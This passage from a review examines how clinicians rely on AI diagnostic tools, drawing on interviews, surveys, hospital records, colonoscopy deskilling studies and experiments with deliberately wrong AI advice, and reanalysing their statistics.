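Rai and colleagues call this a dominant factor in trust, but the counts for clinicians are close. Of the 20 clinicians, six named agreement with their own beliefs or experience, eight agreement with other trusted sources, and seven evidence of accuracy and validation.

Agreement is a reasonable first check, since a tool that constantly contradicts an experienced doctor on easy cases is probably faulty. But frequent agreement doesn't show a doctor who is more likely to be right when she and the tool differ. If she reads 90 of every 100 films correctly, two tools could each agree with her on 90 films, yet one might differ only on the films she misread and the other only on films she read correctly.

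| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 88 | 82 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Only the tool right | 8 | 2 |
| Only the doctor right | 2 | 8 |
| Tool's accuracy | 96% | 84% |

The two tools would seem equally credible to her, but tool A is right in eight of its ten disagreements with her, and tool B in only two. She should therefore usually follow tool A when it disagrees with her, and usually keep her own answer when tool B does. Agreement with tool B is also less reassuring, because about 9% of the answers she shares with it are wrong, compared with about 2% for tool A.

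To tell the tools apart, she would have to find out whether she or the program was right each time they disagreed. Doctors at the Singapore clinic can do this because a radiologist eventually reports every film, and some did gain confidence from seeing the program match those reports. But one doctor would learn slowly. If she ordered two X-rays a day and disagreed with the program on one film in ten, she would have about one disagreement a week. At the same rate, the 587 films the program handled across the clinic in ten weeks would produce about 59. An audit of all the doctors' disagreements could therefore tell the tools apart within months, while one doctor might need a year.

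The fifth step of the rule avoids part of this problem. Doctors pass every disagreement with the tool to an expert, so they don't have to know whether they or the tool are usually right. This doesn't help when the doctor and the tool make the same mistake, which happens on eight in every hundred films with tool B.

### Clinicians who can't check the tool

The third and fifth steps assume that the clinician can form a view worth comparing with the tool's. At the Singapore clinic, doctors who were confident in reading X-rays found the program a useful addition. Less confident doctors, who might seem to need the program most, got the least help from it because they preferred to wait for the radiologist whatever it showed.

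Among melanoma clinicians, three experienced melanographers had noticed new colleagues relying heavily on the AI. Another melanographer said that she relied on it most when she started, and less as she saw more skin and more diagnoses. One dermatologist had at first expected AI to help beginners more than experts but came to believe the opposite, because a user needs experience to know when to ignore it. Partridge calls this a conundrum because novices have the most to gain from an accurate AI but are the least able to recognise its errors.

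The rule works differently for novices and experts. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time, a novice 60% and an expert 95%, and that their errors are independent. The novice disagrees with the tool in 42 of every 100 cases, and the tool is right in 36 of those. The expert disagrees with it in only 14 of every 100, and the tool is right in 4 or 5 of those.

An expert who disagrees with the tool will usually be right, but a novice will usually be wrong, so he should follow the tool if nobody is available to help. He will find it hard to spot the cases in which it misleads him. If he escalates every disagreement, his seniors will have to review three times as many cases as the expert would send them. He and the tool will also both be wrong in about 4% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the expert and the tool.

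Novices may still benefit from forming a view before they see the AI's, because that is how they learn. Several participants feared that using AI as a guide would stop beginners from developing their own judgement. An experienced melanographer wondered whether she would lose her own skills. These concerns are about the future, and the interviews can't show whether anyone's skills declined.

### What surveys have found

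Researchers can use interviews to learn how clinicians reason, but not how common each view is. Surveys include more people, although the results may still be unrepresentative if only those with strong opinions reply.

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, most of whom worked in intensive care or emergency medicine. The researchers couldn't calculate a response rate because they had recruited through flyers and word of mouth as well as email lists. Only 22 of the respondents had used AI in clinical practice.

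The survey asked whether respondents would trust AI recommendations for four kinds of patient.

| Patient | Would trust AI somewhat or strongly |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 75% |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 47% |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 44% |
| In the emergency department, not yet diagnosed | 44% |

The main difference was between stable patients and everyone else. The other three percentages did not differ significantly from one another, so the survey doesn't show trust falling steadily as patients become sicker.

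It is also unclear whether respondents were judging how accurate AI would be or how much harm a mistake would do. Someone might trust AI less in intensive care for either reason. The first concern calls for better evidence about accuracy, while the second could justify extra checks even if the tool were equally accurate for all patients.

In a small follow-up exercise, the researchers gave five of the clinicians a case of septic shock. The clinicians were sceptical of AI for routine decisions, such as the first round of fluids, but more open to it for complex ones, such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. This does not fit well with the idea that clinicians simply want AI kept to easy cases. Five people are too few to overturn the survey result, but their responses suggest that the type of decision matters as well as how ill the patient is.

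*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists in a US national teleradiology practice, whose members read scans remotely. It covers a tool in routine use that marks possible bleeding in the skull on CT scans. The paper gives no response rate.

About half of the radiologists surveyed (50.8%) trusted the tool when it agreed with their own reading, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted. Many had a reason for this caution, since only 18.5% thought false alarms were acceptably infrequent. In their comments, radiologists blamed many false alarms on calcium deposits and image artefacts, such as blurring when the patient moves. Among the 23 specialists in brain imaging, 52.2% thought the time spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's benefits, compared with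 23.8% of the other radiologists.

However, the question about conflict combines two situations. A tool may flag a scan that the radiologist thinks is clear, or find nothing on a scan where the radiologist sees blood. False alarms are a good reason to doubt the tool's flags, but they have little bearing on whether to believe it when it finds nothing.

The largest of these surveys is the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. It surveyed 1,692 US physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026, though fewer answered some of the questions. According to the association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023.

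In the survey report, the 81% combines the 72% of physicians who used AI for at least one task with the 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered, out of 1,342 who answered the question. The 2023 survey had no separate category for unsure physicians, so it is fairer to compare its 38% with the 72%. The later survey also listed 17 tasks, up from 15.

Most of this use had little to do with diagnosis. The most common task was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. Questions about diagnostic reliance apply directly only to this group, and the headline figure is nearly five times as large.

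The physicians' wishes fit the working rule fairly well. Of those who answered, 88% said it was important that a trusted body validate a tool's safety and efficacy and monitor it over time. More were concerned about medical students and trainees losing skills (70%) than about losing their own (28%). Concern about their own skills was more common among physicians in their first ten years of practice (35%) than among those with over 30 years' experience (21%).

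### Why stated trust is weak evidence of behaviour

In the teleradiology survey, 6.2% of respondents said they looked less thoroughly after the AI tool found nothing. Del Gaizo and colleagues caution that this figure doesn't measure how often it happened. Radiologists might not notice that they are looking less closely, or might be reluctant to report it even in an anonymous survey.

Other answers in the same survey suggest that a tool can influence people who say they don't trust it. Only 3.1% trusted the tool when it conflicted with their own reading, but 30.8% said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their decisions. A few said they consulted colleagues more as a result.

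Answers to hypothetical questions are even less direct evidence of behaviour. Most of the Emory respondents had never used AI in practice, and the survey asked about AI recommendations in general. A clinician who claims to trust AI for stable patients might stop after a week of false alarms from a real tool, while having nobody else to ask at night might lead another to follow a warning in intensive care despite claiming to distrust AI there.

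People may also misjudge what influences them. In the American Medical Association's survey, recommendations from colleagues and leaders ranked well below validation as reasons to adopt a tool. In the Singapore interviews, doctors talked about validation but also described being swayed by what their colleagues did.

Watching clinicians solve cases, even invented ones, can show their behaviour more directly than interviews or surveys. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) asked 12 US clinicians to think aloud while working through two complex cases with an LLM available. In 86% of the encounters, the clinicians used the LLM to look up facts, such as a drug dose, instead of asking it to help with the decision. In 70%, they scanned its answer for a particular detail without reading it in full. The second figure is less certain because the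 researchers had to judge from transcripts how the clinicians were reading.

One hospital doctor settled on an antibiotic plan and then asked an LLM only about the dose of one drug. The LLM also gave its reasoning and some alternative treatments, but he stopped reading once he had found the dose. He said he was only looking for the part that told him whether his plan was okay. In a survey, he could truthfully have said that he forms his own view first and never lets AI make the decision, and researchers would not have learned that he skipped the part of the LLM's response most likely to reveal a mistake in his plan.

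## Records of routine use

Hospital records show what clinicians decided for thousands of patients, without depending on the clinicians' memory or candour. But the records rarely include the correct diagnosis or what the clinician thought before seeing the AI tool's output, so researchers have to infer reliance from patterns of agreement between clinicians and the tool.

### Disagreements about clots in the lung

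*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, published by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis in January 2026, uses unusually detailed records of 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism. In one US academic hospital system, 389 radiologists signed these scans between 2012 and 2024. The system's eight sites adopted an AI tool at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious slice. Other scans keep their place and get a grey marker.

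The researchers used language software to extract each radiologist's diagnosis from the written report. They had the tool's results for only 53,880 scans, so the agreement figures cover fewer than half of the total.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flagged a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| Tool found no clot | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Agreement averaged 97% across radiologists when the tool found no clot and 84% when it flagged one. The paper concludes that radiologists accept negative results more readily, which can be rational because a tool's negatives are often more reliable than its positives. But the gap in agreement doesn't prove that these radiologists accepted negatives more readily. They overruled about 940 positives and 850 negatives, and the percentages differ mainly because the tool returned eight times as many negatives.

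The same gap could appear even if no radiologist looked at the tool. Suppose 10% of patients have a clot, and the radiologist and the tool each detect 92% of clots and clear 99% of the other patients, with independent errors. They would agree on 84% of the tool's positives and 98% of its negatives, which is almost exactly what the table shows. The radiologists probably did use the tool, but agreement rates alone aren't enough to determine how much. Running the tool on scans from before the rollout would help by showing how often radiologists agreed with results they couldn't see.

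For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan, so she may often have formed a view before seeing the alert. The records don't include these first judgements, so they can't be compared with the radiologists' reports. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the rollout and 10.3% afterwards, so the tool either changed few diagnoses or added about as many as it removed.

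### Why radiologists rejected fewer positives over time

In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the tool's positive results. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. The paper offers three possible reasons. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that these results were usually right, they may have stopped checking them carefully (automation bias), or the hospital's concern about missed diagnoses and liability may have encouraged them to agree with the tool.

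Which explanation is more plausible depends on how many flags were right. If 88% were right throughout, radiologists at first rejected at least 18 correct flags in every 100, and the fall in the rejection rate to 12% could be entirely due to better judgment. If only 70% were right, the first-year rejection rate matched the share of wrong flags, and by year two radiologists were accepting at least 18 wrong flags in every 100.

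The paper has no reference standard for checking which flags were right. DePry and colleagues pooled accuracy from studies of two commercial tools, which allows a rough estimate. At 10% prevalence, a tool with that accuracy would flag 10.9% of scans, close to the 10.7% flagged here, and 85% of its flags would be right. On that estimate, radiologists rejected too many flags in the first year and about the right number later. Their early behaviour would then resemble the automation neglect seen in experiments. But the pooled studies varied widely, and even in the later period radiologists may have rejected some correct flags and accepted some false ones.

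Over the same years, the vendor also improved the tool's interface, and four of the sites adopted the tool after the first year. A staggered rollout lets researchers compare sites that have a tool with sites that don't yet, which helps separate the tool's effect from general trends. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to do this in later work, so the current results only describe what happened.

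Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% of patients before the rollout to 5.13% afterwards, a difference about five times its standard error, although deaths within a year barely changed. The rise weakens the paper's claim that patient mortality was roughly unchanged. It isn't good evidence that the tool did harm, because the share of scans from emergency departments also rose, from 56% to 75%, and the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic.

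### Differences between radiologists

By year five, the median radiologist rejected almost none of the tool's positives, while those at the 95th percentile for rejections rejected about half. The 95th-percentile rate had fallen from about 65% at the start to 30% in year two, then risen again. The paper suggests that some radiologists may have deferred too much to the tool at first and later judged more independently again.

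Part of the spread is probably chance, because many radiologists saw few flags. The median radiologist read about 65 of these scans a year, and the tool would flag about seven of them. If every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting a flag, 41% of those who saw seven flags would reject none, and about 4% would reject three or more.

Women accepted 88% of positive results and men 82%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time, and the paper tested several other characteristics, so this difference needs confirming. Agreement was not clearly related to experience, the number of scans a radiologist read or the time of day.

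The tool also recorded how often a radiologist moved the cursor over the preview image in an alert. The paper uses this frequency as a measure of engagement and divides 153 radiologists into four groups by it.

| Average share of alerts the radiologist hovered over | Positive results accepted |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

Radiologists who rarely hovered and those who hovered most accepted the same share of flags, possibly for different reasons. The paper suggests that the first group was bypassing the tool, while the second was examining its evidence and finding reasons to reject it. The contrast resembles the one at Urbanside, where breast radiologists glanced at marks and lung radiologists investigated them.

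The paper also suggests that moderate engagement may be a "sweet spot", but high agreement is desirable only if the flags are right. Causation could also run from disagreement to hovering, because a radiologist who sees no clot has a reason to open the preview and see what the tool flagged. A radiologist who never hovers may still have examined the same artery on the full scan.

### What second scans can reveal

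The study had no reference standard, so it examined patients who had another scan within 30 days. Of the 35,896 patients whose first scan had a result from the tool, 1,375 (3.8%) were scanned again in that period, although a figure caption gives the number as 4,095.

In some of these patients, the radiologist had first diagnosed a clot that the tool did not flag. On the second scan, the radiologist and the tool both found no clot in 54% of these patients and both found one in 15%. In the remaining 31%, only the radiologist found one. In other patients, the radiologist had first rejected the tool's flag. On the second scan, both found no clot in 65% of these patients and both found one in 31%. The radiologist did not reject a flag again in any of them.

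The 54% figure is prominent in the abstract but describes very few people. The reported percentages and test statistics are consistent with groups of 48 and 26 patients. Although there were no repeated rejections among the 26 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%.

A second scan doesn't show whether the first diagnosis was right, because a clot may have dissolved under treatment or formed since the first scan. Even when the radiologist and the tool had both found a clot the first time, both found one again in only 36% of repeat scans. Doctors also chose whom to scan again, probably favouring patients who were getting worse or whose diagnosis was in doubt, so the 96% who weren't scanned again may have been quite different.

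### Cardiologists and a heart ultrasound tool

In stress echocardiography, doctors use ultrasound to look for parts of the heart wall that move abnormally when exercise or a drug makes the heart work harder. Abnormal movement suggests coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. Mahdavi, White and colleagues compared cardiologists' readings with those of the tool EchoGo Pro in 854 patients (*Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, 2026). The patients came from the arm of a UK trial in which doctors received the tool's report.

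| Cardiologist's reading | Tool: high risk | Tool: low risk | Tool could not analyse the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 38 | 77 | 38 |
| No disease | 36 | 474 | 181 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 7 | 3 |

The cardiologists' readings contradicted 36 of the tool's 74 high-risk results (49%) and 77 of its 558 low-risk results (14%). The paper's headline figure of 60% agreement counts every scan the tool couldn't analyse as a disagreement. When both the cardiologist and the tool gave a definite result, they agreed 82% of the time, mostly that the patient had no disease. Of the patients whom either the cardiologist or the tool classified as positive, both did so for only 25%, compared with 73% for the embolism tool.

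In some of these conflicts, both the cardiologist and the tool may have been right. The cardiologists were looking for abnormal movement, while the tool estimated whether an artery was at least 70% narrowed. A patient with a 60% blockage that affects movement, for example, could correctly get a positive reading from the cardiologist and a low-risk result from the tool. The analysis doesn't compare the disagreements with a later diagnosis, and it is unclear whether the cardiologists settled on their readings before or after they saw the report.

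Disagreement was more common in patients with other conditions. It occurred in 28% of patients with known coronary disease and 16% of those without it. The figures were 26% and 16% for diabetes, and 22% and 14% for high blood pressure. Mahdavi and colleagues see this as a weakness of tools that use only images, because a cardiologist also knows the patient's history.

A simpler explanation is that these patients probably have more positive scans, and the cardiologists and the tool disagreed most on positive results. Disagreement would then be more common among these patients even if the tool read their scans as accurately as anyone else's. The paper also compared patients on one condition at a time, although many have several.

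The tool declined to analyse 222 scans (26%) because of poor image quality, so cardiologists could not rely on it for those patients. Such refusals are a form of deferral, in which a system leaves a case to the clinician instead of giving a result. The cardiologists could interpret all but three of the 222 scans. The tool declined more often for men and for patients with a family history of coronary disease, and less often for those with high cholesterol, but the reasons are not clear from the study.

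The trial records don't include reasons for the disagreements, but Mahdavi and colleagues surveyed 61 UK consultant cardiologists about AI tools in general. The main reasons these doctors gave for caution were the risk of a wrong diagnosis or harmful treatment, AI's lack of information about the patient's wider situation, and their own legal liability. If an AI tool's result conflicted with their own judgment, most said they would order more tests, ask a colleague or review the patient's records.

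On average, the cardiologists wanted to be 69% sure of their own diagnosis of disease before they would take no further action when a tool found none. When the tool found disease and they had not, they wanted to be 65% sure of their own finding. Cardiologists with more confidence in AI wanted to be more certain in the first case, by about 8 percentage points for each step on a five-point scale. It makes sense to want a stronger reason for overruling a tool one considers more accurate, although the paper calls this result paradoxical.

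### When radiologists choose whether to use AI

In the PRAIM study, radiologists in Germany's breast screening programme could decide for each mammogram whether to use AI. The study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, a conference decided whether to call the woman back. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI.

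The software was made by Vara, a company whose staff were among the researchers. It tagged 57% of mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist read one of these as normal, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

The safety net produced unusually good records of reliance because radiologists had to commit to a judgement before seeing the alert. They saw an alert for 2,233 mammograms and changed their assessment for 1,077 (48%). These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the second reader might have caught some of them.

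The researchers don't yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. If none of the women with rejected alerts had cancer, radiologists accepted every correct alert. If 5% of them did (58 women), radiologists accepted only 78% of the correct alerts. The researchers plan to follow the women for two to three years to find out.

Radiologists saw the "normal" tag before reading the mammogram, so it could influence how carefully they looked. Those using the AI software spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a safety net. They still sent 5.2% of the tagged mammograms to the conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. Accepting every "normal" tag would have avoided those recalls but missed the 20 cancers.

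Radiologists working without the AI software found 25 cancers among the mammograms it would have tagged "normal", or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 in the AI group. The tag may have made radiologists less thorough, but the difference is based on 45 cancers and could also reflect which mammograms radiologists chose to read with AI.

That choice skewed the study's comparison of readings with and without AI. Some radiologists saw in the worklist which mammograms the AI had tagged "normal", read those with the AI software and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The group without AI therefore had more of the difficult cases. Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias", and they had to change their planned analysis.

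The researchers estimated how likely each mammogram was to be read with AI, based on who its two readers were and whether the AI had tagged it "normal". They gave the most weight to mammograms that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it. This adjustment changed the results considerably.

| Per 1,000 women screened | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
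| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubled the apparent gain in cancer detection, from about 8% to 17.6%, and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. Several alternative analyses gave similar answers. In a check that should have found no effect, the researchers found a difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so they could have missed a moderate bias. The adjustment also couldn't account for anything the radiologists noticed in an image that the "normal" tag didn't capture. If radiologists moved the most worrying mammograms to the other software, the study may understate the benefit of AI.

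These radiologists used AI selectively, but partly for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The AI software at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once, and its annotations didn't display properly beside those made in other programs, which was awkward in conferences. When radiologists switched away from the AI software, they also lost its safety net on the mammograms where it might have helped. In the group without AI, the software rated 3,140 mammograms suspicious enough for an alert, but the radiologists couldn't see those alerts.

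### Detection without AI after months of using it

A clinician can catch a tool's mistakes only if she can still do the task herself. Researchers can test this in colonoscopy, because doctors often work both with and without AI in the same clinic. They look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer, and a common measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

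In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

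Before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the drop is real and the patients were otherwise alike, about one patient in 17 had an undetected adenoma that the same doctors would previously have found.

The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients. The study also had no comparison group of centres without AI over the same months, so a seasonal change or other trend could look like an effect of AI.

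Workload may also have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. The second figure excludes the first 100 at each centre, so the true increase may have been larger. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI.

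It is also unclear how much the drop matters to patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, was almost the same in both periods. But each period had only about 40 to 50 of them, and the confidence interval includes changes of nearly half in either direction.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have searched less actively rather than lost skill. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months how to recognise an adenoma. An eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, cited in a published letter about the Polish study, found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for AI to mark something might keep that habit when they work without it.

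In another letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a more benign possibility they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on AI to spot growths may put their effort into other parts of the examination, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. The Polish study didn't measure whether this happened. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off.

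In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, the Polish researchers called the work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also said that existing trials of AI in colonoscopy may overstate its benefit. A review of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If using AI makes doctors worse at examinations without it, the comparison groups in those trials may have performed below their normal level, and part of the apparent gain would only offset that decline.

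Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens after AI is taken away. Thirteen doctors in Norway did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
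|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they stopped using it, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse than before they had used it, after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI use compared with before was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent in the Polish study was 0.69. A lasting loss as large as the Polish drop therefore looks unlikely, though the two studies counted different growths and a smaller loss is still possible.

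The results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, it could persist in clinics where AI is available only on some days. But the Norwegian study can't show that a temporary effect existed, and the Polish drop may have had another cause.

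The Norwegian trial also had no comparison group that never used AI. Its less experienced doctors did their final examinations about 17 months after their first, on average, so gains from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced.

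There is even less evidence about beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

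## Experiments with wrong AI advice

Hospital records rarely show whether the clinician or the AI was right. Researchers can avoid this problem by using cases with known answers and deciding in advance which ones will come with wrong advice. They compare clinicians' decisions on those cases with their decisions when the advice is right or when there is none. In many of these experiments, the researchers write the advice themselves and present it as an AI's output.

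Comparing wrong advice with right advice shows how much the quality of the advice matters. An experiment also needs a group or a round without AI to show whether clinicians with wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone.

### Mammograms with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The system suggested the right category for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. It then suggested a wrong category for 12 of the other 40.

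The table's last column combines the results for the 28 right suggestions and the 12 wrong ones. The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
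| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Wrong suggestions had a large effect on all three groups. The experiment is known for showing this over-reliance, but it also showed a good deal of under-reliance. The radiologists were wrong on about a fifth of the mammograms for which the suggestion was right. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%, higher than the two less experienced groups.

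According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they did not compare the results with reading without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the others, the radiologists would have made more mistakes on them even without AI. Such a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain a fall from 80% to 20%, but it makes the exact size of the effect uncertain.

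### Cancers that the software missed

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with commercial software that marks suspicious areas. The researchers used the software's real errors, choosing 14 cancers that it had missed and 14 mammograms without cancer that it had flagged.

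On the cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at slightly fewer points per second with the software (0.44 compared with 0.47). This small change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

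A missing mark could affect even a radiologist like Dr I at Urbanside, who would never cancel a biopsy over one, because it may make her less likely to worry about the area at all.

Although the software wrongly flagged 14 mammograms without cancer, the readers raised fewer false alarms on them with the software than without it, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when they read it unaided, but only two did so with the software. The software had given its own marks scores of 10% to 35%, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

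Another possible explanation is that the readers were less willing to recall women in the second round, which would have led them to miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, whatever the software marked. Their results on the 26 cancers that the software marked correctly would help to settle this, since a general reluctance to recall women should have lowered sensitivity for those cancers too. Every reader used the software in the second round, so the order of the rounds could also have affected the results.

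The researchers suggest that vendors should set their software to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss false marks. But median reading time rose from 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

Wrong advice has had similar effects on other tasks. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants, and reports that wrong advice lowered performance in 9 out of 10 studies. The two mammography experiments had too few participants to be included, so these results are additional evidence. However, a count of studies doesn't show how large the effect is, and the studies differed in what they compared wrong advice with.

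### Physicians with an LLM

Qazi and colleagues tested whether wrong advice from an LLM would mislead physicians who had learned about its weaknesses. They report the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

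The physicians could choose whether to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. One group received all six recommendations unaltered, and the other received three unaltered and three in which the researchers had planted errors.

Three other physicians scored each answer on its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. They didn't know who had received which advice.

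| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a single piece of flawed advice, because half of the advice the second group received was sound. If that group also scored 84.9% on the three cases with sound advice, it must have scored about 62% on the three with flawed advice, a drop of 23 points.

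The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how often an LLM can be wrong before it does more harm than good. The results are consistent with these physicians scoring either 75% or 84% on their own, for example. At 75%, sound advice would have raised their score by 10 points and wrong advice would have lowered it by 13, so the LLM would do more good than harm unless it was wrong in more than about 43% of cases. At 84%, sound advice would have raised their score by only 1 point and wrong advice would have lowered it by 22, so the LLM would do more harm than good if it was wrong in more than 4% of cases.

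It also can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it. It does show that 20 hours of training was not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. (A later trial from the same project, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested prompts meant to reduce the problem.)

Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias. However, they measured the physicians' answers and not how carefully the physicians checked the advice, so some of the drop may be due to over-reliance without automation bias.

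### Whether it matters that the advice comes from AI

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have this effect. If they are right, a colleague's mistaken note could have lowered the physicians' scores just as much, and the trial isn't evidence of a problem specific to AI.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Each participant received six correct suggestions and two wrong ones. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but some participants read that they came from an AI system and others that they came from an experienced radiologist.

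Radiologists gave the advice lower ratings when they believed it came from AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. Their accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians' was about 38 points higher. These results support the objection and are another example of clinicians' stated opinion of a tool not matching their reliance on it.

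But the experiment tested only the effect of the label. Humans chose the errors, and a real AI system's errors may be easier or harder to spot. An LLM can also give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. The results are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference between the two labels.

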